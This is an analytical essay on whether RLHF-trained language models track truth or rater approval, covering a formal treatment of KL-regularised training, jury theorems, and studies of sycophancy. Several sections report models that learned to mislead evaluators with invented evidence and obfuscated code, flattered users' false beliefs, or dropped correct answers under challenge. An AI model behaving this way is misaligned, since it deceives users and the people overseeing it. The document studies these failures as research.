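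### Changing the fact and changing the ratings

If a model tracks one target while people judge it against another, an experiment should be able to separate the two. We could change the fact and the ratings one at a time and see which change affects the output. Reynolds doesn't describe the test in this form, but it follows naturally from his suggestion to change one thing about a system's situation and observe how it responds.

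Suppose a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead and the raters approve reports of 3.2 mg. For the first comparison, researchers replace it with a sample that contains 6.4 mg but keep the old ratings. For the second, they put the original sample back and train a fresh copy of the model on ratings that favour 6.4 mg. Write p(f, r) for the probability that the model reports 6.4 mg when the sample contains f and the ratings favour r. Then:

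effect of the fact = p(6.4, 3.2) − p(3.2, 3.2)

effect of the ratings = p(3.2, 6.4) − p(3.2, 3.2)

The following made-up results show how often three different systems might report 6.4 mg.

| System | Nothing changed | Fact changed | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, trained on the ratings | 2% | 2% | 90% |
| Reads the assay, not trained on the ratings | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| Reads the assay, trained on the ratings | 2% | 60% | 45% |

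For the system with no tools, the fact has no effect and the ratings have an effect of 88 percentage points. The last system responds to both, so calling it either "truth-tracking" or "approval-tracking" would leave out one of the two effects.

However, holding the ratings fixed is artificial, because a rater who reads the assay herself would normally change her rating when the sample changed. Keeping the old ratings prevents the changed fact from affecting training through her. A model trained by careful raters could then show no effect of the fact, even though the facts had shaped its training through their ratings.

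We therefore need another comparison, in which the researchers change the sample before training and let the raters respond. If the raters check the assay, they will favour 6.4 mg and the model will probably learn to report it. If they don't, they will keep favouring 3.2 mg and the model will keep reporting that. The original test can't distinguish these two models, because both respond to ratings, but only the first model's answer depends on how much lead is in the sample.

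Once training has ended, a model without tools responds to neither a new sample nor a new set of ratings, so its answerability to the raters is also only derivative. Changing the fact before training can reveal derivative answerability to the lead, while changing it afterwards can reveal live answerability.

Researchers can't change how much of the brain people use, so they would have to run the test with other facts. Some facts change on their own. If a tax threshold rises in April and most raters remember the old one, their ratings no longer match the fact. Swapping the documents that a search tool finds is easier, but it changes a record and not the fact. If a model repeats a false threshold from a doctored tax guide, its answers depend on the guide, which is an advantage only if the guide is usually right.

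A change in the output isn't necessarily an improvement either. A model that reported 1.6 mg whenever the sample contained 6.4 mg would be sensitive to the lead but wrong about the amount. Reynolds therefore requires that a correction bring the output closer to the target.

### Nozick and sensitivity

Changing the fact to see whether the output changes resembles Robert Nozick's 1981 proposal about knowledge. He suggested that someone knows a claim only if she wouldn't believe it if it were false, a condition philosophers call sensitivity. Becker and Black find earlier versions of it in work by Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman, and connect it with the ability to tell situations where a claim is true from those where it isn't. Dacela explains that Nozick also required that the person would still believe the claim if it remained true in a slightly different situation.

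The clinician's belief about the lead is sensitive if she gets it from the assay, because a different amount would have led her to a different belief. It might not be sensitive if she is guessing from the patient's age. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Nozick therefore applied his condition to beliefs held by a particular method. The method has much the same role in his account as the arrangement has in Reynolds's.

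Nozick was giving conditions for knowledge, which requires belief, but an output can be answerable to the facts even if the model believes nothing. His condition also concerns whether the person would believe the claim, while answerability includes the possibility that someone will later correct or withdraw it.

Nozick's condition doesn't hold the ratings fixed either. If the lead had been different, careful raters might have found out, so sensitivity allows their ratings to differ too. The condition is therefore closer to the comparison in which raters can respond to the change than to the one in which researchers freeze their verdicts. It also doesn't separate derivative from live answerability. If the Titanic had sunk a day later, the records would have shown the later date, and a model trained on them would probably give it. But if a tax threshold changes after training, the same model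 will go on giving the old one.

Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* explains the main reason with the example of George, who can see his hands. Under the requirement, George can know that he has hands, because he wouldn't believe it if he had lost them. But he can't know that he isn't the handless victim of a demon who deceives him into thinking he has hands, because if he were, he would still believe he wasn't. It seems absurd to accept both verdicts.

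This objection does little damage to Reynolds, who uses "truth-tracking" in a more modest sense that doesn't define knowledge. It isn't absurd to say that an assay can detect a change in the amount of lead without detecting a fault that makes every sample read 3.2 mg. Laboratories use standards because assays can miss such faults.

Another objection, from Saul Kripke, does matter for anyone who runs the two-way test. Henry is driving through a county that, unknown to him, is full of fake barns. The fakes are always green and the real barns are always red. When he sees a real one, his belief that there is a red barn is sensitive, because a fake would have looked green. But his belief that there is a barn isn't sensitive, because a fake would have fooled him. It seems strange that he could know there is a red barn without knowing there is a barn.

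A model could pass the lead test through a similar accident. If the 6.4 mg samples all came in vials with blue caps, a model with a camera might learn to report the higher figure whenever the camera showed a blue cap. To rule this out, researchers would need to vary the cap color independently of the lead content.

Many philosophers prefer a condition called safety, which a belief meets if the person could not easily have held it when it was false. To apply this to a model's answer, we would check how often the model gives that answer wrongly in similar situations. That is useful to know, but we still wouldn't know whether the facts or the ratings produced the answer. A model's answers on a subject could be safe simply because its raters are very unlikely to be wrong about it.

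### Where the arrangement ends

An arrangement needs a limit on who counts as part of it. If it included everyone who might ever notice a mistake, almost any chatbot would have all of science's ability to correct errors. Reynolds counts a reviewer only if her check can still affect the output, or what people do with it, within a stated period.

That helps, but people still choose the period, the task and the target. Suppose a hospital chatbot suggests drug doses and a pharmacist reviews each one before a patient receives it. The chatbot and pharmacist together may have good corrective control, while the same chatbot on a patient's phone at home may have none. Both descriptions are accurate, so a company could advertise the hospital arrangement when its customers mostly use the chatbot at home.

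Reynolds replies that our interests determine which claim we test but not whether the claim is true. He also requires researchers to state the target, the task and what would count as failure before they see any results. They should then report separately how often a check happens and how well it works when it does. A company whose pharmacist catches nearly every error she sees would then also have to disclose that she reviews only one dose in 200.

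This is a good answer for predicting how a system will perform. It doesn't determine which boundary a court or regulator should use when something goes wrong, because that partly depends on who should have been checking.

Our interests also affect which target we use. In response to Ruyant, Reynolds allows that the same words can be correct within a game of make-believe, false about the world and useful as a piece of writing. A novelist could use Reply B as dialogue, but what it says about the brain would still be false.

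### Which process is reliable

It can also be hard to say what makes a system reliable. Reliabilism, a family of theories in epistemology, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), Conee and Feldman ask which process that is. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. She formed her belief by sight, by recognising the shape of a leaf, and by identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. The last process sounds unreliable, but the obstruction here is glass. Each description fits what she did, but the types of process they describe have different success rates.

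Language models raise the same problem. When a chatbot finds a guideline and gives the right dose, it is answering a medical question, using a search tool and copying a number from a table. It may be much better at some of these tasks than at others. Someone who calls the chatbot "reliable on medicine" may be using its success with guidelines to predict how it will handle a patient who needs a new measurement.

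Conee and Feldman say that a solution must have a principled way to choose the relevant process, give plausible verdicts and remain faithful to reliabilism. They consider the prospects for such a solution "worse than bleak". According to an overview on PhilArchive, it is still unclear whether any proposed solution succeeds.

Reynolds proposes to describe the process by the routes that constrain it, such as records, tools and checks, and by how these routes have corrected one another. Researchers would have to settle this description before looking at performance, so they couldn't choose whichever one gave the verdict they wanted. This partly meets the demand for a principled choice. The quality of the verdicts depends on whether such descriptions predict success on new tasks better than simpler ones do, and Reynolds accepts that his account loses this role if they don't.

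The problem doesn't undermine target mismatch itself. We can say that Reply B is false and that raters approved it even if we haven't decided which type of process produced it.

### Whether available information explains the same pattern

Reynolds proposes a clinical experiment to test his distinctions between routes. Some questions would be about recommendations that a model could find in guidelines, while others would require a current measurement from a particular patient. Access to records should help mostly with the first kind, and a measuring tool mostly with the second. If searching the records helped equally with both, that would count against the account.

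But a simpler theory predicts the same pattern. Records contain the information that answers the first kind of question, and measurements contain the information that answers the second. It isn't obvious why we also need routes and corrective control.

Reynolds's reply depends on what "available information" means. If it means only the relevant information that reaches the system before it answers, two checkers with the same information and the same overall accuracy should be equally useful. But his account predicts that the checker less likely to repeat the model's errors will be more useful, as in the case of the two checkers who were each right 900 times.

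Someone could widen the definition to include what a check adds to the information the system already has, which can explain the difference between the checkers. The broadest version would count all the information that the arrangement uses in its final output. Reynolds admits that behaviour alone could never rule out this version, because one could define it to fit any result. But this version only summarises how well the arrangement used its information. It doesn't explain why, or help us choose between adding a search tool and a better checker.

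Sycophancy seems to be another problem for the simplest version. Suppose a model gives Reply A when someone asks a neutral question about the brain, but Reply B when the user says they believe the myth. It has the same information about brains in both conversations, so we have to mention what training rewarded to explain why the replies differ. The model also has information about the user, as an information theorist could point out, but that doesn't explain why this information changes its answer about brains.

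The disagreement over the wider definitions is partly empirical, and Reynolds had not tested his predictions on real systems when he released the preprint. He used simulated data to check whether his proposed analysis could distinguish the theories. In one simulation, he built in an advantage for his own account to see whether the analysis would find it. In another, the information a check adds was enough to explain the results. In a third, the measurements were too noisy for his account to be useful. In a fourth, his account predicted repairs better but didn't lead to better choices about what to fix. He acknowledges that simulations can't show which of these cases resembles real language models. The preprint seems to have no published reply as of early October 2026.

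## When rewarding approval preserves truth

Reynolds explains how a model can depart from the facts by following its raters, but developers also need to know when this will happen and how far. If we assume training finds the best possible policy for a given reward, we can calculate how often that policy gives true replies and whether more optimisation pressure makes true replies more or less common.

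### The best policy for a given reward

As before, the developers maximise the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the starting model, π₀. For a single prompt x, the policy that does this best is

π_β(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms of this formula, which gives r(x, y) = (1/β) · (ln[π_β(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + ln Z). The KL divergence is the average of ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the policy's own replies, so the quantity to maximise becomes

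(1/β) · ln Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The term ln Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π_β.

Training multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. At β = 2, if one reply's reward is 1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A reply that has zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, however much the raters would have liked it. So if the starting model never produces the true answer to a question, training on approval can't introduce it.

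*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as an update on evidence. The starting model is the prior, and the "evidence" is the assumption that the finished model is optimal. This helps in thinking about the mathematics, but "optimal" means only that the model scores well on the reward.

### Truth and reward

Let T(y) be 1 if reply y is true and 0 if it is false. The average of T is then the rate of true outputs. When β increases slightly, the probability of each reply changes at the rate

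π_β(y|x) · [r(x, y) − average reward under π_β]

Replies that score above the current average become more common, and replies that score below it become rarer. Adding up these changes over all the true replies gives

d/dβ (rate of true outputs) = Cov(T, r)

where the covariance is taken over the replies of the current policy, π_β. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded feature of a reply, of which truth is one example. Because T is always 0 or 1, the covariance is equal to

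p(1 − p) · (mean reward of true replies − mean reward of false replies)

where p is the current rate of true outputs.

A little more training on approval makes a model more truthful on a prompt if its true replies currently score higher on average than its false ones, and less truthful if they score lower. Raters' motives matter only through the scores they give, so raters who choose the true reply only because it is better written will still make the model more truthful.

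### The brain question with numbers

Suppose the starting model answers the brain question with the myth, Reply B, 30% of the time and with the correction, Reply A, the other 70%. If 60% of raters prefer Reply B, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), which is ln 1.5 or about 0.41. Training therefore multiplies the odds of Reply B by 1.5 for each unit of β:

odds of Reply B = (0.3/0.7) · 1.5^β

At β = 1, the odds of Reply B are about 0.64, so the model gives it 39% of the time. The table also shows the results for a group in which only 40% of raters prefer Reply B.

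| β | Reply B, if 60% of raters prefer it | Reply B, if 40% of raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 2 | 49% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.7% |

At β = 5 the model repeats the myth more often than raters prefer it. If the starting model had given each reply half the time, training at β = 1 would have reproduced the raters' 60–40 split exactly, and any further pressure would have exaggerated it. A fairly small majority can therefore produce a model that almost always gives the same reply, so users can't tell how divided the raters were.

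The starting model's confidence also matters. Shapira and colleagues point out that p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model is confident, and suggest that this practically eliminates the effect. That is right when β is small. If the starting model gave Reply B only 1% of the time, β = 1 would raise this to just 1.5%. But β = 5 would raise it to 7% and β = 10 to 37%, so confidence mostly delays the change.

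Real models can also word each answer in many ways, so the average reward for an answer can be a poor guide to the effect of strong training pressure. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1. Most replies that endorse the myth earn 0, but one in twenty is so charming that it earns 3. The false replies average only 0.15, so training at first makes them rarer, and by β = 1 they have fallen from 30% to 24% of all replies. By then the charming replies make up about half of the false ones, which raises the average reward for a false reply to about 1.5. Further training pressure therefore makes false replies more common, and they reach 55% at β = 2 and 90% at β = 3. The covariance has to use the current policy because a lab that compared average rewards only at the start would have predicted that training would keep making the model more truthful.

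### Raters who check

Now suppose that some raters look up the answer. Those who check always prefer the true reply, while 70% of those who don't check prefer the false one. If a share c of the raters check, the share who prefer the false reply is

0.7 · (1 − c)

This falls below one half when c is more than 2/7, so most raters favor the true reply once about 29% of them check. The next table uses the same starting model, which gives the false reply 30% of the time.

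| Raters who check | Raters who prefer the false reply | Reward gap in favour of the false reply | False replies at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 97% |
| 10% | 63% | 0.53 | 86% |
| 20% | 56% | 0.24 | 59% |
| 30% | 49% | −0.04 | 26% |
| 50% | 35% | −0.62 | 2% |

A minority of careful raters can be enough, because some of the raters who don't check choose the true reply anyway. But the first few checkers make fairly little difference. With 10% of raters checking, strong training still produces the false reply 86% of the time, whereas going from 20% to 30% cuts that rate by more than half.

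The 29% threshold assumes that checking always works. If checkers still preferred the false reply 10% of the time, perhaps because they found a bad source or liked the reply's tone, a third of the raters would have to check. The threshold also applies only to this one question. Raters who check 29% of all comparisons might mostly look up obscure dates and rarely check claims they feel sure about, such as the brain myth.

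### Why more raters don't cure a shared error

Hiring more raters is no substitute for getting them to check the facts. The reward model estimates what share of raters prefers each reply, and a larger sample only makes that estimate more precise. If 60% of the people a lab could hire prefer Reply B, asking ten thousand of them will establish this more reliably than asking ten.

The best-known argument for trusting large groups is a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It is relevant here because a policy under very strong pressure gives the majority's choice almost every time. Suppose a vote has one correct answer, and the voters are independent and equally likely to be right. If each voter is right more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.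 For example, if three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right 34% of the time and exactly two are right 44% of the time, so their majority is right 78% of the time.

By the same reasoning, when each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. If each is right only 40% of the time, as when 60% of raters prefer the myth, the majority of three raters is right 35% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

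The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes Condorcet's optimistic conclusions about large groups as controversial, and much of the difficulty lies in the assumption that voters are independent. Dietrich and List write in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that voters are independent only if they have no more recent common influence than the fact they are voting on. Jurors usually have one, because they all hear the same evidence in court. Raters who check a model's assertions may be in a similar position. If they all use one website, and it is right about 90% of questions, they will tend to be wrong together about the rest, and adding more raters will not make the majority right much more than 90% of the time.

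*Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, a set of slides, proposes asking whether votes are independent once everything that influences all the voters, including misleading evidence, is held fixed. This condition is more realistic, but voters can meet it and still mostly be wrong about a particular question. Of the 1,000 training questions in the earlier example, 100 concern popular misconceptions. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time on the other 900 and 40% of the time on the misconceptions. A majority vote of 101 raters cancels out random errors, but it is almost always wrong when most raters tend to make the same error. The majority would therefore be right about nearly all the ordinary questions but only about two of the misconceptions, whereas a single rater would get about 40 of those right. A lab that knew only the raters' overall accuracy, 76%, might wrongly expect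 the majority to be almost infallible.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. A lab faces this tension whenever it trains its raters. Giving them all the same guidelines and reference sites will probably make each rater more accurate, but it also makes them more likely to share any remaining errors. For the brain myth, the shared guidance is clearly worth it, since raising each rater's accuracy from 40% to 90% matters far more than keeping them independent. Where the reference site is wrong, a lab might do better with raters who use different sources.

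### Training and sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues apply the covariance result to replies that take the user's side. For prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, they define A(x, y) as how strongly reply y to prompt x endorses that belief, from 0 to 1. A policy's sycophancy is the average of A over its replies to these prompts. For example, if a model fully endorses a myth in 30% of its replies to users who believe it, and not at all in the rest, its sycophancy on that question is 0.3.

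This definition counts agreement whatever its cause. A model that learned the ten-percent myth from its training text and would repeat it to anyone would score as badly as one that repeated it only to believers. To tell the two apart, we would also need to ask each model the question neutrally. But Shapira and colleagues mainly want to know how the score changes during training, and their definition works well for that.

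When every reply either agrees or corrects, they show that training increases sycophancy on a prompt if and only if

average of exp(β · r) over agreeing replies > average of exp(β · r) over correcting replies

where both sets of replies come from the starting model. Under weak pressure, this amounts to asking whether agreeing replies have the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, the few highest-scoring replies dominate the averages, as the charming ones did above.

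They then trace the reward gap back to the raters. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting reply, they convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply to log-odds, then average over all pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, agreement has the higher average reward if and only if this average is positive. If it can't, the average has to be large enough to outweigh the model's errors.

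Agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the rest are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average reward, in log-odds, is −0.09 because the absurd replies lose so heavily. Very weak training would make the model slightly less sycophantic. Stronger training would soon eliminate the absurd replies and then reward agreement.

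To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing test sets and added a user's doubt or mistaken guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they instructed a model to endorse the user's view in 64 replies and correct it in another 64. They scored the replies with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

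That also means the corrections scored higher on most prompts, and on those prompts more pressure should make a model less sycophantic. The exact percentage is uncertain because the two sets of replies came from different instructions and may have differed in style as well as in agreement. One example prompt suggests that the chatbot's favourite colour is blue, which is not really a misconception.

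Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts how selecting for reward changes a model's replies. Instead of training a new model, they used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others. The theory predicts this, but the test is not very demanding, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the replies. It does show that the gap carries over from one model's replies to another's, since different models wrote the replies for the two steps. They also found that an existing RLHF model was more sycophantic than the version it was trained from, which fits the theory too, though it is only one pair of models.

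Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest λ that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(M₁/M₀)}

M₁ is the average of exp(β · r) over agreeing replies, and M₀ is the average over correcting replies. Of all the policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the resulting one is provably the closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. In the brain example, λ is ln 1.5, which cancels the reward gap exactly, so the model still gives Reply B 30% of the time at every β. The correction stops training from making the problem worse but doesn't remove the falsehoods that were already there.

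The penalty also requires a detector that recognises agreement, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. A harder problem is knowing when the user is wrong, because the penalty applies only then. This is easy for the brain myth, but with a disputed medical claim, the people who label the user's belief as false could make the same mistake as the raters. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, although they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which penalising agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

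All these results assume unlimited comparison data and a training process that reaches the ideal policy. Real training only approximates these conditions, so the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

### When truth scores higher and still loses

Under the policy formula, if a true reply scores higher than a single false alternative, more pressure always makes the true reply more likely. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner for which a higher score doesn't guarantee this. The learner chooses between a true reply, which earns approval with probability p_T, and a fluent falsehood, which earns it with probability p_F. It treats fluency and accuracy as opposite ends of one scale, so it assumes that if the falsehood earns approval with probability θ, the truth earns it with probability 1 − θ.

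Suppose the true reply earns approval 80% of the time and the false one 60%. A learner that starts by giving only false replies finds that 60% of them succeed and infers that true ones would succeed 40% of the time. It therefore never switches. A learner that starts with true replies sees 80% succeed, expects falsehoods to succeed 20% of the time, and doesn't switch either. Xu and colleagues show that truth is the only stable outcome if and only if

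p_T > 0.5 > p_F

A learner that estimated the two probabilities separately would need only p_T > p_F. If both replies usually fail, the one-scale learner switches back and forth between them, because each failure makes the other reply look better.

An experiment tested these predictions on six language models by listing the results of earlier choices in the prompt. It mostly used the parallel case of agreeing with a user's error. The models' choices largely fitted the theory, but the experiment changed only the prompt, not the models' parameters, so it is weak evidence about what RLHF does.

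The trap also may not arise in standard RLHF. If raters compare the true reply directly with the false one, each wins exactly when the other loses, so p_T and p_F add up to 1. The learner's assumption is then correct, and the two conditions for truth to win are the same. The trap arises only if each answer's rating can change independently, as with a thumbs-up button under each answer. A chatbot that learned only from such a button might keep giving a popular wrong answer because it had never tried a better one.

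## What experiments show about raters and trained models

Whether approval training makes a model more truthful depends on which replies raters prefer, and no formula can determine that. Researchers have compared raters' choices with answer keys, trained models on such choices, and graded those models' answers for accuracy. They have also examined the networks' internals to find out whether a model that gives a pleasing falsehood still represents the fact.

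### What raters prefer

Much of the early evidence comes from one study. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted this model:

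P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they have the same amount. αᵢ measures how much the feature matters to raters. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with named features in place of a neural network's score. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices the researchers held back for testing, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters does on this data.

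Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters preferred, though not always the best. Raters were also more likely to prefer a truthful reply. Both effects were fairly small, since no single feature changed the probability of a reply being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues tested this more directly by collecting 266 misconceptions and writing prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive but false reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The bare corrections therefore probably scored low largely because they were short.

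These percentages describe a reward model, but the researchers also showed each pair of replies, one false and one a fuller correction, to five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers mostly preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't use the internet, so they were like the raters who don't check. They also hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, and people who had might well be more difficult to persuade.

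The researchers deliberately made the test severe by generating 4,096 agreeing replies to each prompt and using a reward model to pick the most appealing one. Ordinary sycophantic replies would presumably win less often.

More recent work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is fairly weak on average. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often right. They used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and to score how far each reply agreed, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. They applied this to Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena (where visitors to a public website vote between two models' replies) and Community Alignment (a dataset with annotators in five countries).

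In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. It also depended on what the user had claimed:

| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
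| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The first row is mostly reassuring, since someone who says something true deserves agreement. The last row is more worrying. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured replies that endorsed mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, though Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred replies that challenged them. The main breakdown doesn't cover plainly false factual claims, such as the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains.

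The exact figures depend on the grading model. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with two other models, any two graders agreed only 54–61% of the time on which reply was more agreeable, or whether the replies were equally agreeable. But the gap was positive in every dataset with all three graders.

Excluding ties, raters in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time. In the brain example, a similar majority of 60% preferred Reply B, and strong training exaggerated that preference until the model nearly always gave the myth. So even this weak preference could matter a great deal on prompts where the more agreeable reply is false.

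These studies can count some of the raters' choices as mistakes only because the answer key comes from a source other than the raters. This doesn't refute Arai and Tsugawa's view that feedback determines what is correct, but anyone worried by the 45% figure has already rejected that view for factual questions.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports experiments in which researchers trained models on such preferences and then had people judge the outputs. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 programming students to judge the programs, with bonuses for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes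 for each program, which they could run on their own tests.

The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, with different reward models. One imitated the judgments of people who had tried, without a time limit, to tell which answers were correct, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This rule imitated the students, who tended to run two or three easy tests, and it predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict did.

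| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of correctness | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of these runs. In the first, evaluators misjudged the trained model's answers more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version.

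Before training, the models also invented evidence and made bad arguments, but these were often irrelevant or inconsistent enough to notice. After training, the question-answering model gave invented statistics and consistent arguments. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so students relied on running tests instead of reading it. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

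For comparison, the researchers also rewarded models for correctness. The question-answering model was rewarded only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted grew far less than in the original runs. The question-answering reward ignored the quality of the argument, so the explanations were unconvincing and readers often marked themselves as unsure. On programs, the students' confidence became a better predictor of whether the code was right.

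This comparison shows that the models could have become more accurate under this kind of training, but the approval-based rewards didn't make them do so. That is good evidence for Reynolds's claim that a model can follow its raters closely and still fall short of the standard by which people judge its answers.

This result is awkward for Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument. The people whose judgments produced the first reward were trying to judge correctness, much like the judges in the argument's example. But the model's answers were hardly any more accurate, so we can't attribute the extra approval to internal states that carried better information about the passages. The argument could still apply where raters have better access to the facts.

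Someone who thinks that models assert nothing can accept all these numbers, since the readers were only judging whether an answer was right.

### When feedback helps

Human feedback has also made models more truthful, as OpenAI reported for WebGPT in 2021 and InstructGPT in 2022. WebGPT could search the web and collect passages to support its answers, so raters could compare the answers with their sources. This is probably the closest early example of raters checking a model's claims.

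In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) got mixed results with ordinary preference data. They trained four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 25% on average. The models improved on a test of everyday morality, where they failed to recognise 56.8% of wrongful acts before training and 38.3% or 40.3% afterwards, depending on the training method.

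However, the researchers asked whether each act in the morality test was against human morality, and every act was wrong, so the correct answer was always yes. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would also have improved. The same models went from agreeing with fewer than 40% of a set of stereotypes to agreeing with more than 80%, so at least part of the moral improvement may have come from a greater tendency to agree.

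Most of the fall in accuracy on TruthfulQA came during supervised fine-tuning, before any reward was used. In this step, Li and colleagues trained the models to imitate replies that crowdworkers had chosen, so approval had already influenced what the models copied.

### Sycophancy in newer models

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the new version flattered users too much. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Small-scale tests with users had looked good. This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, but it fits target mismatch well, since following users' approval more closely seems to have made the answers worse. "What users approve" can also mean several things, since some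 people who clicked thumbs-up may have been glad to see the update withdrawn. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) mentions in its references both the withdrawal and a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy, which OpenAI has used since.

Sycophancy was common well before that update. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged a correct answer. Suggesting a wrong answer reduced a model's accuracy by up to 27%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a similar result by Laban and colleagues, in which asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models. It also warns that the test's wording matters, since models respond quite differently to a question than to a flat assertion with the same content.

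The most thorough study of where sycophancy comes from, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the usual explanation. It covers three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Its tests measured how often the models gave up a correct answer under pressure, sided with the user's stated opinion and protected the user's self-image. The table averages the results over the three models.

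| Test | Text prediction only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The biggest changes mostly came before preference training. A plausible reason is that much of the conversation in a model's training text is between people being polite to each other. Sharma and colleagues had also noticed sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, and some forms of it grew during that stage.

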